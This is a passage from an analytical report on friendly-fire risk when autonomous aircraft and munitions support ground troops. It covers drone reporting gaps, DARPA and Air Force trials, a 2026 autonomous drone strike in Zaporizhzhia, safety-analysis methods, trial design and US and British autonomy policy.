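- The drone needs to detect how busy the crew are. It should report a threat to their aircraft at once, but hold back a minor sighting while they are occupied.
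- The crew must be able to correct the drone's reports. If it reports two unknown trucks that the pilots recognise as friendly civilian vehicles, they need to fix this before the report goes up the chain of command.

Other gaps concerned authority. The drone could recommend changes to a plan, but only the commander's staff could alter or approve the boundaries that control where units operate. If the link failed, the drone could have evidence that a boundary was wrong but no authorised way to change it. Drake and colleagues also concluded that, before using such an aircraft, the Marine Corps would need a policy on autonomous decisions to kill.

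Their communications plan gives each of four links 20 seconds to connect, and the drone returns to base if the emergency satellite link loses contact "for 80 seconds". That could mean 80 seconds in total, or 80 seconds on the last link after 60 on the others. Troops walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 112 metres in the first case and 196 in the second. A crew would need to know which meaning is correct to predict when the drone will turn back.

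The same method can be applied to the truck at the bridge:

| Task | Who performs it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that troops are crossing | Platoon leader | The munition cannot observe the decision to cross |
| Hold the attack | Munition's operator | Nobody has told the operator why it is necessary |
| Change the area | JTAC, with the commander's approval | The platoon leader may not know that the crossing requires a change |
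| Apply the new area | Munition | The JTAC cannot see whether the change has taken effect |

The munition performs only the last of these tasks, so better target recognition alone would leave most of the gaps open. The simplest remedy is probably a procedure in which the platoon leader waits to cross until the JTAC confirms that the munition has the new boundary.

The Naval Postgraduate School study didn't measure how often such gaps cause errors. It also assumed that the drone could identify targets and keep track of the situation throughout the mission, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem. The study is useful because it shows what people would have to supply even if the drone could do both.

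### Faster orders with people at both ends

A digital system can shorten the time between a request and an attack without choosing any targets. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Persistent Close Air Support programme in July 2010. The programme connected a ground controller's tablet to equipment on the aircraft so that the controller and aircraft could share target and sensor data. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that DARPA gave 500 tablets to ground forces in Afghanistan to test the ground equipment in trials that ended in 2013.

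The first test of the full prototype took place during a Marine exercise on 27 March 2015. Ground troops used a tablet to send a target's position to an MV-22 Osprey, which fired a non-explosive Griffin missile from 4.5 miles away and hit it. Defense One's *Marines, DARPA show what real-time air support looks like* (2015) reports that the attack took just over four minutes, against a goal of six. The Osprey carried a crew, who had their own tablet linked to the troops (DARPA, 2015).

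Later that year the system flew 50 successful sorties on an A-10 attack aircraft near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. DARPA's *PCAS Prototype Completes Successful Tests on A-10 Thunderbolt II Fighter* (2015) reports that a person acting as JTAC, in coordination with the pilot, could command a strike with as few as three clicks.

Raytheon, which integrated the system, told Airforce Technology that it had cut response times from nearly an hour to under six minutes. That comparison is generous because an hour is an upper figure. DARPA's *Persistent Close Air Support* gives "up to an hour" as the time to confer, get into position and strike, which includes flying time that a tablet can do little to shorten. Defense One puts the older method at half an hour or more. Four minutes is a large improvement even on that, but it comes from one attack in a planned exercise.

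Of the tests described here, these trials are the closest to real close air support, but they are evidence about digital coordination rather than autonomy, because a person on the ground chose the target and a crew could question the choice. Faster coordination still improves safety, since troops have less time to move between the request and the attack. AFCEA also reported a warning against relying on the system alone for communication, because losing it would cut off both the tablet's shared picture and the conversation.

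### A target choice that never reached the steering

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that could change targets after release. Before take-off, a mission planner loaded limits and a list of approved "plays", each a preset behaviour that the bombs could begin under certain conditions. The Air Force therefore called the bombs semi-autonomous.

In the first flight test, in December 2020, an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory, or AFRL, described what happened:

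1. The bombs made radio contact with each other, and their sensors detected a GPS jammer.
2. Their software checked the preloaded limits and found that the jammer was not the highest-priority target.
3. The bombs' software jointly identified the two targets with the highest priority.
4. Because someone had loaded the wrong software, or loaded it wrongly, the new commands never reached the navigation system.
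5. Without the new locations, the bombs hit a preset fail-safe location.

Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* confirms the software-loading error and calls the test a partial success, but describes the fault as a failure to pass targeting updates between the weapons. AFRL's more specific account places the failure between the software that chose the targets and the system that steered the bombs, which also explains how the bombs could coordinate their choice of targets and still miss them.

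Anyone who saw only the messages between the bombs would have concluded that the test was working. Reading the target location back from the navigation system could have revealed the problem. Crews in a bomb-on-coordinate attack read the coordinates back from the weapon to catch this kind of error.

The fail-safe location worked on a test range. Near friendly troops, people would have to choose the location as carefully as a target and keep checking it, because a platoon could walk onto a spot that was empty at launch. The platoon would also need to know about the fail-safe location.

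Four bombs flew together in the second test, on 19 February 2021, according to AFRL (2021). In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs, and AFRL (2021) reported that the flight met all three of its objectives. None of the tests was a close support mission, and the laboratory had said after the first test that it did not intend to field the technology on this bomb.

### Software that chose the object to strike

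On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings of a New York Times investigation. The attack was a deep strike in the sense that it hit a city behind the front with no Russian troops nearby. The Molniya drones are cheap and have a range of only 30 to 60 kilometres, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

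Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that an operator set each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that software on board then picked an object there, such as a propane tank. In the terms used for the munition at the bridge, a person chose the area and the target class, and the software chose the individual target. The evidence varies in strength:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering them by radio.
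- Investigators found small Nvidia computers containing terrain images and code for recognising certain kinds of object. The code shows what the software could look for, but not necessarily what it selected that day.
- Reporters photographed two other drones and the computers inside them. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so that link depends on the Ukrainian investigators.

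Other Ukrainian reports from before and just after the attack support the claim that Russia was using such drones there. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) quotes a warning from the defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov, published three days earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that the head of the regional administration announced the first confirmed shootdown of the autonomous version that week.

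Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia is believed to have caused without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), made the narrower claim that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

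The drone did not hit the object it had apparently selected. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, so the deaths are weak evidence of how well the software recognises targets. They are more relevant to whether operators can correct a drone's course late in flight. An operator with live video might have chosen to steer over the building or away from the people, but the drone had no antenna, so nobody could redirect it.

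### Supervising several vehicles at once

One advantage people claim for autonomy is that a single person can direct several aircraft. Research on controlling robots in the early 2000s produced a simple estimate of how many:

capacity ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If each vehicle can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the capacity is:

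60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4

While one vehicle works alone for 60 seconds, the operator can spend 20 seconds on each of three others. If the vehicles need more help and can go only 30 seconds before needing 40 seconds of attention, the capacity falls to:

30 ÷ 40 + 1 = 1.75

In practice this means one vehicle. Two would need 80 seconds of attention in every 70-second cycle, so one would regularly have to wait.

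The formula assumes that:

- the vehicles are alike and their times don't vary;
- their requests arrive in turn, never together;
- the operator attends to one vehicle at a time and switches instantly;
- the operator has no other work.

A JTAC rarely works under such conditions. If the JTAC needs 10 seconds to recall what each vehicle is doing, the interaction time in the first example rises to 30 seconds and the capacity falls from four vehicles to three. If the JTAC also spends half the time talking to the platoon and the commander, that leaves enough time for one vehicle and half the time needed for a second. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell later extended the formula to include the time vehicles spend waiting for an operator.

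Requests are especially likely to arrive together in close support. If a platoon crosses a boundary, all four vehicles may need new limits at once. If each update takes the JTAC 20 seconds, the fourth vehicle waits a minute before the JTAC starts on it. A single command that makes every vehicle hold its attack would be much safer than four separate updates.

Near friendly troops, neglect time also depends on how quickly information about them goes out of date. An aircraft might fly and search well for ten minutes alone, but if its record of a moving platoon is reliable for only 30 seconds, it needs an update that often. Better flying software would not lengthen that interval, but automatic position reports could supply the updates without using the JTAC's time.

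The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and carry out parts of a mission on their own. Penney (2022), a researcher at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, cited industry studies in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* suggesting six or seven of them for each piloted aircraft. If each interaction took 20 seconds, a pilot could supervise seven only if each could go two minutes without attention, and even then would have no time left to fly or watch for threats. Penney warned that pilots would not find the aircraft useful if managing them interfered with the pilots' own mission. She thought developers had paid too little attention to how the aircraft would work with people.

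General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, followed by Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. According to General Atomics, an F-22 pilot also used a tablet to direct one of its MQ-20 drones in flight that October. None of these flights involved close air support. The aircraft would need further testing with moving ground troops before anyone could judge whether a pilot and a JTAC could direct them safely in that role.

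### What speed gains and late correction saves

Supporters of autonomy argue that it removes the delay and fatigue that cause human errors. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* claims that autonomous navigation makes drone strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, and that target recognition eases the burden on operators affected by fatigue, stress or uneven skill. This is plausible for drones that would otherwise lose their link or need constant steering, but a higher success rate against enemy targets doesn't show how often the same drones would hit friendly forces.

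Autonomous systems still rely on people, some of them tired, to set the area, load the software and keep the friendly positions current. The loading error in the Golden Horde test shows that a mistake on the ground can cause a failure even when the software works correctly in flight, though nothing suggests that fatigue caused the error.

Whether it is worth giving up a live link to avoid human error depends partly on how long friendly troops have to move after the order. The figures in this example are invented, because no public source appears to give measured ones. In 1,000 attacks, friendly troops enter the danger area at a steady rate, making 20 attacks unsafe over six minutes. People with a live link stop 60 percent of the unsafe attacks but make 6 other dangerous errors because they are tired. An autonomous munition with no link avoids those 6 errors but cannot receive a late correction.

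| Time from order to attack | Attacks that become unsafe | Dangerous attacks with live human control | Unsafe attacks the munition must detect itself to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 7 | 9 | None |
| 6 minutes | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 67 | 33 | 34 |

When attacks last two minutes, people with a live link stop only about 4 unsafe attacks but make 6 errors from fatigue, so the munition does slightly better alone even if it cannot detect friendly troops at all. In a 20-minute search, the munition has to recognise about half the dangerous situations without help to match live control. For the shortest attacks, the figures are biased towards live control because the table is based on people stopping 60 percent of unsafe attacks, and they would probably stop fewer with so little time. The figures are also biased towards the munition because they include no errors that it might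 add.

The claim that autonomy makes attacks safer is therefore most believable for a quick attack on a fixed target when the recorded position of friendly troops is up to date, and least believable for a loitering munition searching an area that troops may enter. A munition that flies itself can also carry a receiver for abort calls, which would allow late correction for as long as the link worked.

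## Finding and reducing coupling failures before use

A loitering munition's receiver, navigation and target recognition can each pass the manufacturer's separate tests. In the bridge example, the munition would still have attacked the friendly truck even if all three had worked perfectly. Multiplying reliability figures doesn't reveal this problem. If four parts each work in 99 percent of missions and fail independently, all four work in about 96 percent of missions. That figure accounts for broken parts but not for missions in which every part works and the JTAC and the munition have different positions for the troops.

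Engineers can try to prove that the whole team is safe, but any such proof rests on assumptions about the people in it. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) attempts such a proof for a simulated air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot. When tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, the software compares the GPS position with positions from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor, then warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable. The pilot agrees or disagrees. The paper specifies what the pilot and the software each had to do and uses a program to check that the team would meet its safety requirements if both did it.

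One of those requirements was that the aircraft must keep using its current sensor if the pilot rejects the warning. This protects the pilot's authority, but if the pilot is wrong to reject the warning, the aircraft will keep using a false position and the proof will still hold. The proof also assumes that the pilot answers every warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers for future work, although these are a large part of the problem in close support.

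The Naval Postgraduate School's *Beyond Human Error*, an undated project summary, states that current assurance methods, including the US military's system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, are not good enough for human-machine teams. It adds that no method links safety goals for a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify. That claim is too strong, because the air taxi study made this link for two scenarios, but a battle would involve many more.

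### Four ways a clearance can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that can happen when every component works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that safety is a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the losses are friendly troops killed by the attack and friendly troops killed because support did not come.
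2. Draw the control structure, showing who directs whom and what feedback comes back. The commander directs the JTAC, who directs the aircraft, and position reports, readbacks and video travel the other way.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe if someone fails to give it, gives it in the wrong conditions, gives it at the wrong time, or lets it last for the wrong length of time.
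4. Work out why each of these could happen, including what the controller might wrongly believe.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to one control action, the JTAC's clearance for an autonomous aircraft to attack.

| Clearance | Possible cause | Safeguard | How the safeguard can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given, while the enemy overruns a platoon | The aircraft's "in" call never arrives, so the JTAC waits for it and the aircraft waits for clearance | The aircraft repeats the call until it gets an answer | The repeats go over the same broken link |
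| Given when unsafe | The JTAC's display shows an old position for the platoon | The aircraft reports the friendly position it is using, and the JTAC compares the two | Both positions come from the same tracking feed, so they match |
| Given at the wrong time | Clearance for the first vehicle arrives late, when the aircraft has turned to a second | The clearance carries the target's number, and the aircraft rejects a mismatch | Tracking software has moved the number to the second vehicle |
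| Left in force too long | The JTAC thinks the clearance covered one attack, but the aircraft treats it as valid for 20 minutes | The clearance has an expiry time that both sides confirm | The aircraft sets its clock by satellite, and false signals have made the clock slow |

A conventional reliability analysis could easily miss the first row, because nothing breaks on the aircraft and no weapon hits the wrong place. The fourth row matters more under Type 3 control, and for a munition that searches an area by itself, than in ordinary close air support, where a Type 1 or 2 clearance covers a single attack.

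Satellite signals supply both position and time. The interference in the fourth row that makes the aircraft misjudge its position can therefore also make it treat an expired clearance as valid, which would be a common-cause failure.

STPA lists scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Its results also depend on the analysts' knowledge. A team that didn't know a number can jump from one vehicle to another would probably consider the third safeguard sound.

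### Looking for failures while the design can still change

In December 2025 three engineers at Synoptix published a method for finding such problems early in a project, when changes cost less. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start with the points where a person and a machine exchange information, whereas STPA starts with the losses to prevent. Their method has five steps:

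1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes. Each follows its own loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at a different speed.
2. Mark every point where information or an instruction crosses between them.
3. Apply a general list of failure types to each crossing.
4. Adapt those failures to the particular job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

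The list of failures comes from two "lenses". The human intent lens concerns whether people will use the machine as its designers meant, or will misuse it, abuse it or disuse it (ignore it when it could help). The machine behaviour lens covers six properties of the machine's output. The close support examples below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| Property | What the analyst asks | Example in close support |
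|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The software labels one truck in ten as a tank |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the mislabelled trucks belong to one ally |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two requests with identical data bring different recommendations |
| Stability | Does a small change in input cause a large change in output? | "Safe to attack" switches on and off as a platoon walks near the 400-metre limit |
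| Uncertainty | Does the machine take account of doubt and report it? | A ten-minute-old position counts as much as a new one |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the edge of the design conditions? | Recognition collapses in the first snow |

Withdrawing "safe to attack" at 400 metres and restoring it only at 450 would stop the flickering in the stability example, but it would also delay some safe attacks.

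The paper's worked example is an imaginary AI assistant that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. The paper examines the moment when the controller sees the recommendation, which might change too often, make no sense, or take too long to understand. If this keeps happening, the controller may start ignoring the assistant (disuse) or following it without understanding it (misuse). Larwood and colleagues trace these problems to two possible causes: unusual data that the software handles badly, and a landing order that changes whenever the data change slightly.

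One suggested remedy is to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. These patterns need careful interpretation, because a JTAC who accepts 98 percent of an excellent aid's recommendations may be checking every one. Planting a few wrong recommendations in training would show whether the JTAC was checking.

Larwood and colleagues present the example as an illustration and report no trial showing that the method finds more failures than other methods or prevents any. They also give no fixed procedure for the fifth step and leave a separate lens for timing to later work. Both gaps matter for close support, where a message that was correct when sent can be dangerous 30 seconds later.

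### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard in these analyses costs time, equipment or attention, or sometimes stops an attack that was safe.

Some direct evidence supports using independent position sources. In the air taxi simulation, the researchers added an error to the GPS position, and the software was designed to detect it by comparing GPS with the other two sensors. With only two sources, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A third source can help identify it, but it adds weight and cost, and a harmless disagreement between sources may delay an attack. On the ground, a tracking device and a JTAC's receiver may appear to be independent sources when both depend on GPS.

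Showing the age of each friendly position costs little more than space on the screen. The cost rises if the software also refuses to attack when a position is too old. Suppose troops walk at 1.4 metres per second and their reports arrive at random, 30 seconds apart on average. The chance that the latest report is older than a limit is then:

share of attacks that must wait = e^(−limit ÷ average interval)

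| Age limit | How far the troops could have walked | Attacks that must wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 42 m | 37% |
| 60 seconds | 84 m | 14% |
| 120 seconds | 168 m | 2% |

The strictest limit would delay more than a third of attacks. More frequent reports would shorten the delays, but they would add network traffic and give the enemy more transmissions to detect.

Clearance expiry times and conservative lost-link settings, such as flying away without attacking, can leave troops without support while a link is down. Renewing clearances also takes the JTAC's time.

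Displaying the machine's state explicitly lets the operator see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. A display reading "Automatic: will fire when launchers are ready" might have prevented the order that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003. However, the display gives the operator another message to read, and it can go out of date after a link fails because it shows only the last state the machine reported.

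The case for the measures on data age, expiry times, machine state and lost-link settings is based on past accidents and reasoning about how they happened, not on a measured drop in friendly fire.

### Training without the computer

Artillery units keep a slower manual backup for their fire-direction computers. Sheftick (2019), in *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*, reports that the US Army's Field Artillery School brought back instruction in manual gunnery, in which soldiers plot targets on charts and work out the settings by hand. The school had cut this instruction about ten years earlier, when improvements to the fire-direction computer made firing much faster. It reversed that decision because of electronic attacks in Crimea and elsewhere in Ukraine, along with cyberattacks on companies.

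New fire control specialists now learn the maps and the mathematics first, then move to the computer once instructors are satisfied that they understand the basics. Field exercises include switching between the two methods when the computer goes down. Gun crews get less manual training in their first course, because aiming a howitzer by hand is officially a task for more senior gunners.

Colonel Samuel Saine, then the school's assistant commandant, said the change had made soldiers and leaders more proficient because they better understood how everything fitted together. This is plausible, and it answers Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. But Sheftick gives no test scores, error rates or comparison with soldiers who trained only on the computer.

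Manual gunnery would catch some errors and repeat others. A soldier who looks up the target's height on a map may notice that the computer has used zero. But a soldier who plots a friendly position's coordinates by mistake will calculate accurate settings for hitting it, unless the chart also shows where the troops are. Manual work also delays help and can introduce arithmetic mistakes. Training takes time too, though the Army could use some of the hours it hopes to save with its new fire-direction software for chart training.

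Training also has to resemble the real task, and the services have not always checked whether it does. GAO found in 2021 that the Army and Marine Corps had not systematically evaluated the regular training of ground observers who supply target information. Neither had a central system for tracking the training data or an office responsible for monitoring it.

GAO also found that the use of contractors' aircraft to train JTACs grew substantially between 2017 and 2019, and that differences such as airspeed made the aircraft a poor match for some kinds of training. Using a crewed aircraft to stand in for an autonomous one could cause a similar problem, because a JTAC would get used to a pilot who asks questions, which the autonomous aircraft might not do.

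### A trial that could reveal coupling failures

A useful trial would cross three conditions, which means testing every combination of them:

- clear or poor weather;
- a good link, or one with delays and gaps;
- correct machine output, or a plausible error such as an old friendly position.

This gives eight combinations. A control group of human-only teams, with a pilot in place of the autonomous aircraft, would face the same eight. When the machine receives an outdated position, the organisers would give the pilot the same one, so that both groups start with equally bad information.

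The reason for crossing the conditions is that a coupling failure may appear only when two things go wrong together. Suppose these are the shares of dangerous situations in which a team releases a weapon:

| | Correct machine output | Machine error |
|---|---|---|
| Good link | 1% | 3% |
| Poor link | 2% | 12% |

In this invented example, the poor link alone adds 1 percentage point to the rate of unsafe releases, and the machine error alone adds 2. If the two effects added up, teams facing both would release unsafely 4 percent of the time. Instead, the rate is 12 percent, perhaps because people can usually correct the machine's error but need a working link to do so. Tests of one fault at a time would never show the extra 8 points. If the human-only teams showed the same extra increase, autonomy would probably not be the cause.

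The trial should record four results:

- **Unsafe releases**, as a share of the runs in which an attack would endanger friendly troops.
- **Missed valid requests**, as a share of the runs in which troops needed an attack and it was safe.
- **Time** from the request to the release, or to a decision not to attack.
- **Recovery**, meaning whether the team notices the fault and how long it takes to agree again on where everyone is.

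The first two belong together because a team that refuses every request will never make an unsafe release.

Real friendly fire is too rare to measure in a trial of practical size. To detect a fall in unsafe releases from 10 percent to 5 percent, the organisers would need about 430 runs in each group, using the usual standards of 80 percent power and 5 percent significance. To detect a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would need about 47,000 in each group. They would therefore have to plant dangers in the trial, which makes it useful for comparing two arrangements but not for predicting how often either would fail in war. Even if 300 runs produced no unsafe releases, the true rate could still be nearly 1 percent.

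Some sessions should be long and contain very few errors, because a short trial full of errors would not show whether a machine's good record makes the JTAC check less carefully.

US plans rely on looser evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports an October 2026 letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon effort on autonomous systems. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale," they wrote. Those settings are more realistic than a laboratory, but combat has no control group, and a team that correctly refused to attack would earn no credit in a competition scored on speed and hits. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

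### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version already listed failures of human-machine interaction and degraded communications among the causes of unintended attacks.

The 2023 directive sets requirements in several areas:

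- **Human judgement:** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- **Testing:** Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and test again when the system changes after its first operational tests.
- **Failure:** Designers must minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended must stop or ask the operator before continuing.
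- **Display:** The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The failure rule would not have prevented the attack on the truck at the bridge, because that attack was within the time and area limits. The rule might have helped if the commander's intentions had included an instruction about vehicles from the west that the munition could check. A munition without a link cannot receive further instructions, so it can comply with the failure rule only by stopping.

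Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles. A munition that chose its own targets near friendly troops would not fit either exemption. Moving a weapon approved for deep strikes to close support could also require a new approval, because its mission would change.

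The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. A scouting drone, a message gateway or friendly-force tracking software may therefore not be subject to this review, though other testing rules apply to them. Many of the failures described so far started in such equipment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring this equipment under review, but an update to a single gateway might then need senior approval.

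Critics have focused on the wording about judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities of 2012, and the Arms Control Association noted that "appropriate levels" remained undefined. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't infer what the phrase means from how officials apply it.

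### The 2026 rewrite and British policy

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department until 3 September to complete it and required a review every year afterwards. As of early December 2026, no revised text appears to be public. The department may have issued one without publishing it, so the 2023 version, the latest publicly available, may no longer be in force.

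Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that 90 days was too short to analyse the risks to US troops. He asked the defence secretary how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations. His question covers more than the 2023 directive does, because it includes recommendations that a person then acts on.

The existing directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets out how weapons that choose their own targets can gain approval. Officials have nonetheless described the rules as stricter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Targeting doctrine is also moving toward less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg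 report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision under which AI would start actions while people monitor them.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. The bridge munition could satisfy the second option, so British policy, like US policy, does not guarantee a late correction.

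The British text states more explicitly that limits set in advance can count as human control, which at least makes clear what a commander is relying on. The US directive gives more detail on procedure, including which officials must approve a weapon and when. Neither document sets a maximum age for data on friendly positions or a minimum probability that an abort call will get through.

### Stricter approval and the cost of delay

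Supporters of stricter approval want a person to decide on each attack, because people can have information the machine lacks and can be held responsible for the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the AI provisions in the Senate's 2026 defence bill, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that critics call undefined. It would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Those reports could supply some of the missing data on how often such weapons endanger friendly troops.

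Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the 2023 revision, is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to put the central role of human judgement into law. His trust is reasonable when the concern is broken or inaccurate weapons, but it is less reassuring about coupling failures, which reliable weapons can also produce.

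The opposing argument is that troops die while they wait. In a September 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns approvals for counter-drone equipment, not individual strikes, but the principle also applies to close support. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army also wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year.

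A simple calculation shows when an extra approval is worth the wait. It saves friendly lives if:

share of attacks it rightly stops × friendly deaths each would have caused > delay × friendly deaths per minute of waiting

If the approval stops one attack in every 500, and that attack would have killed three friendly soldiers, it saves an average of 0.006 lives per attack.

| Situation | Friendly deaths per minute of waiting | Longest delay worth accepting |
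|---|---|---|
| Scattered fire at long range | 0.001 | 6 minutes |
| Enemy about to overrun the position | 0.02 | 18 seconds |

The figures are invented. They leave out harm to civilians, which would often justify a longer check, and safe attacks that the approver wrongly refuses, which would justify a shorter one. An approver who sees only the machine's own data may stop far fewer than 1 bad attack in 500, and then even a short delay may cause more deaths than it prevents.

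Both sides' arguments depend on knowing how urgent the attack is, and people have misjudged this. Investigators of the 2014 B-1B strike found a false sense of urgency, and the platoon leader near Sangin said that enemy fire had mostly died down before the missile struck. In both cases, the people arranging the attack acted as if it was urgent (the table's second row) when they may have had time to wait (the first row). While the aircraft is on its way, a commander can take a few seconds to ask the troops under fire how long they can wait.
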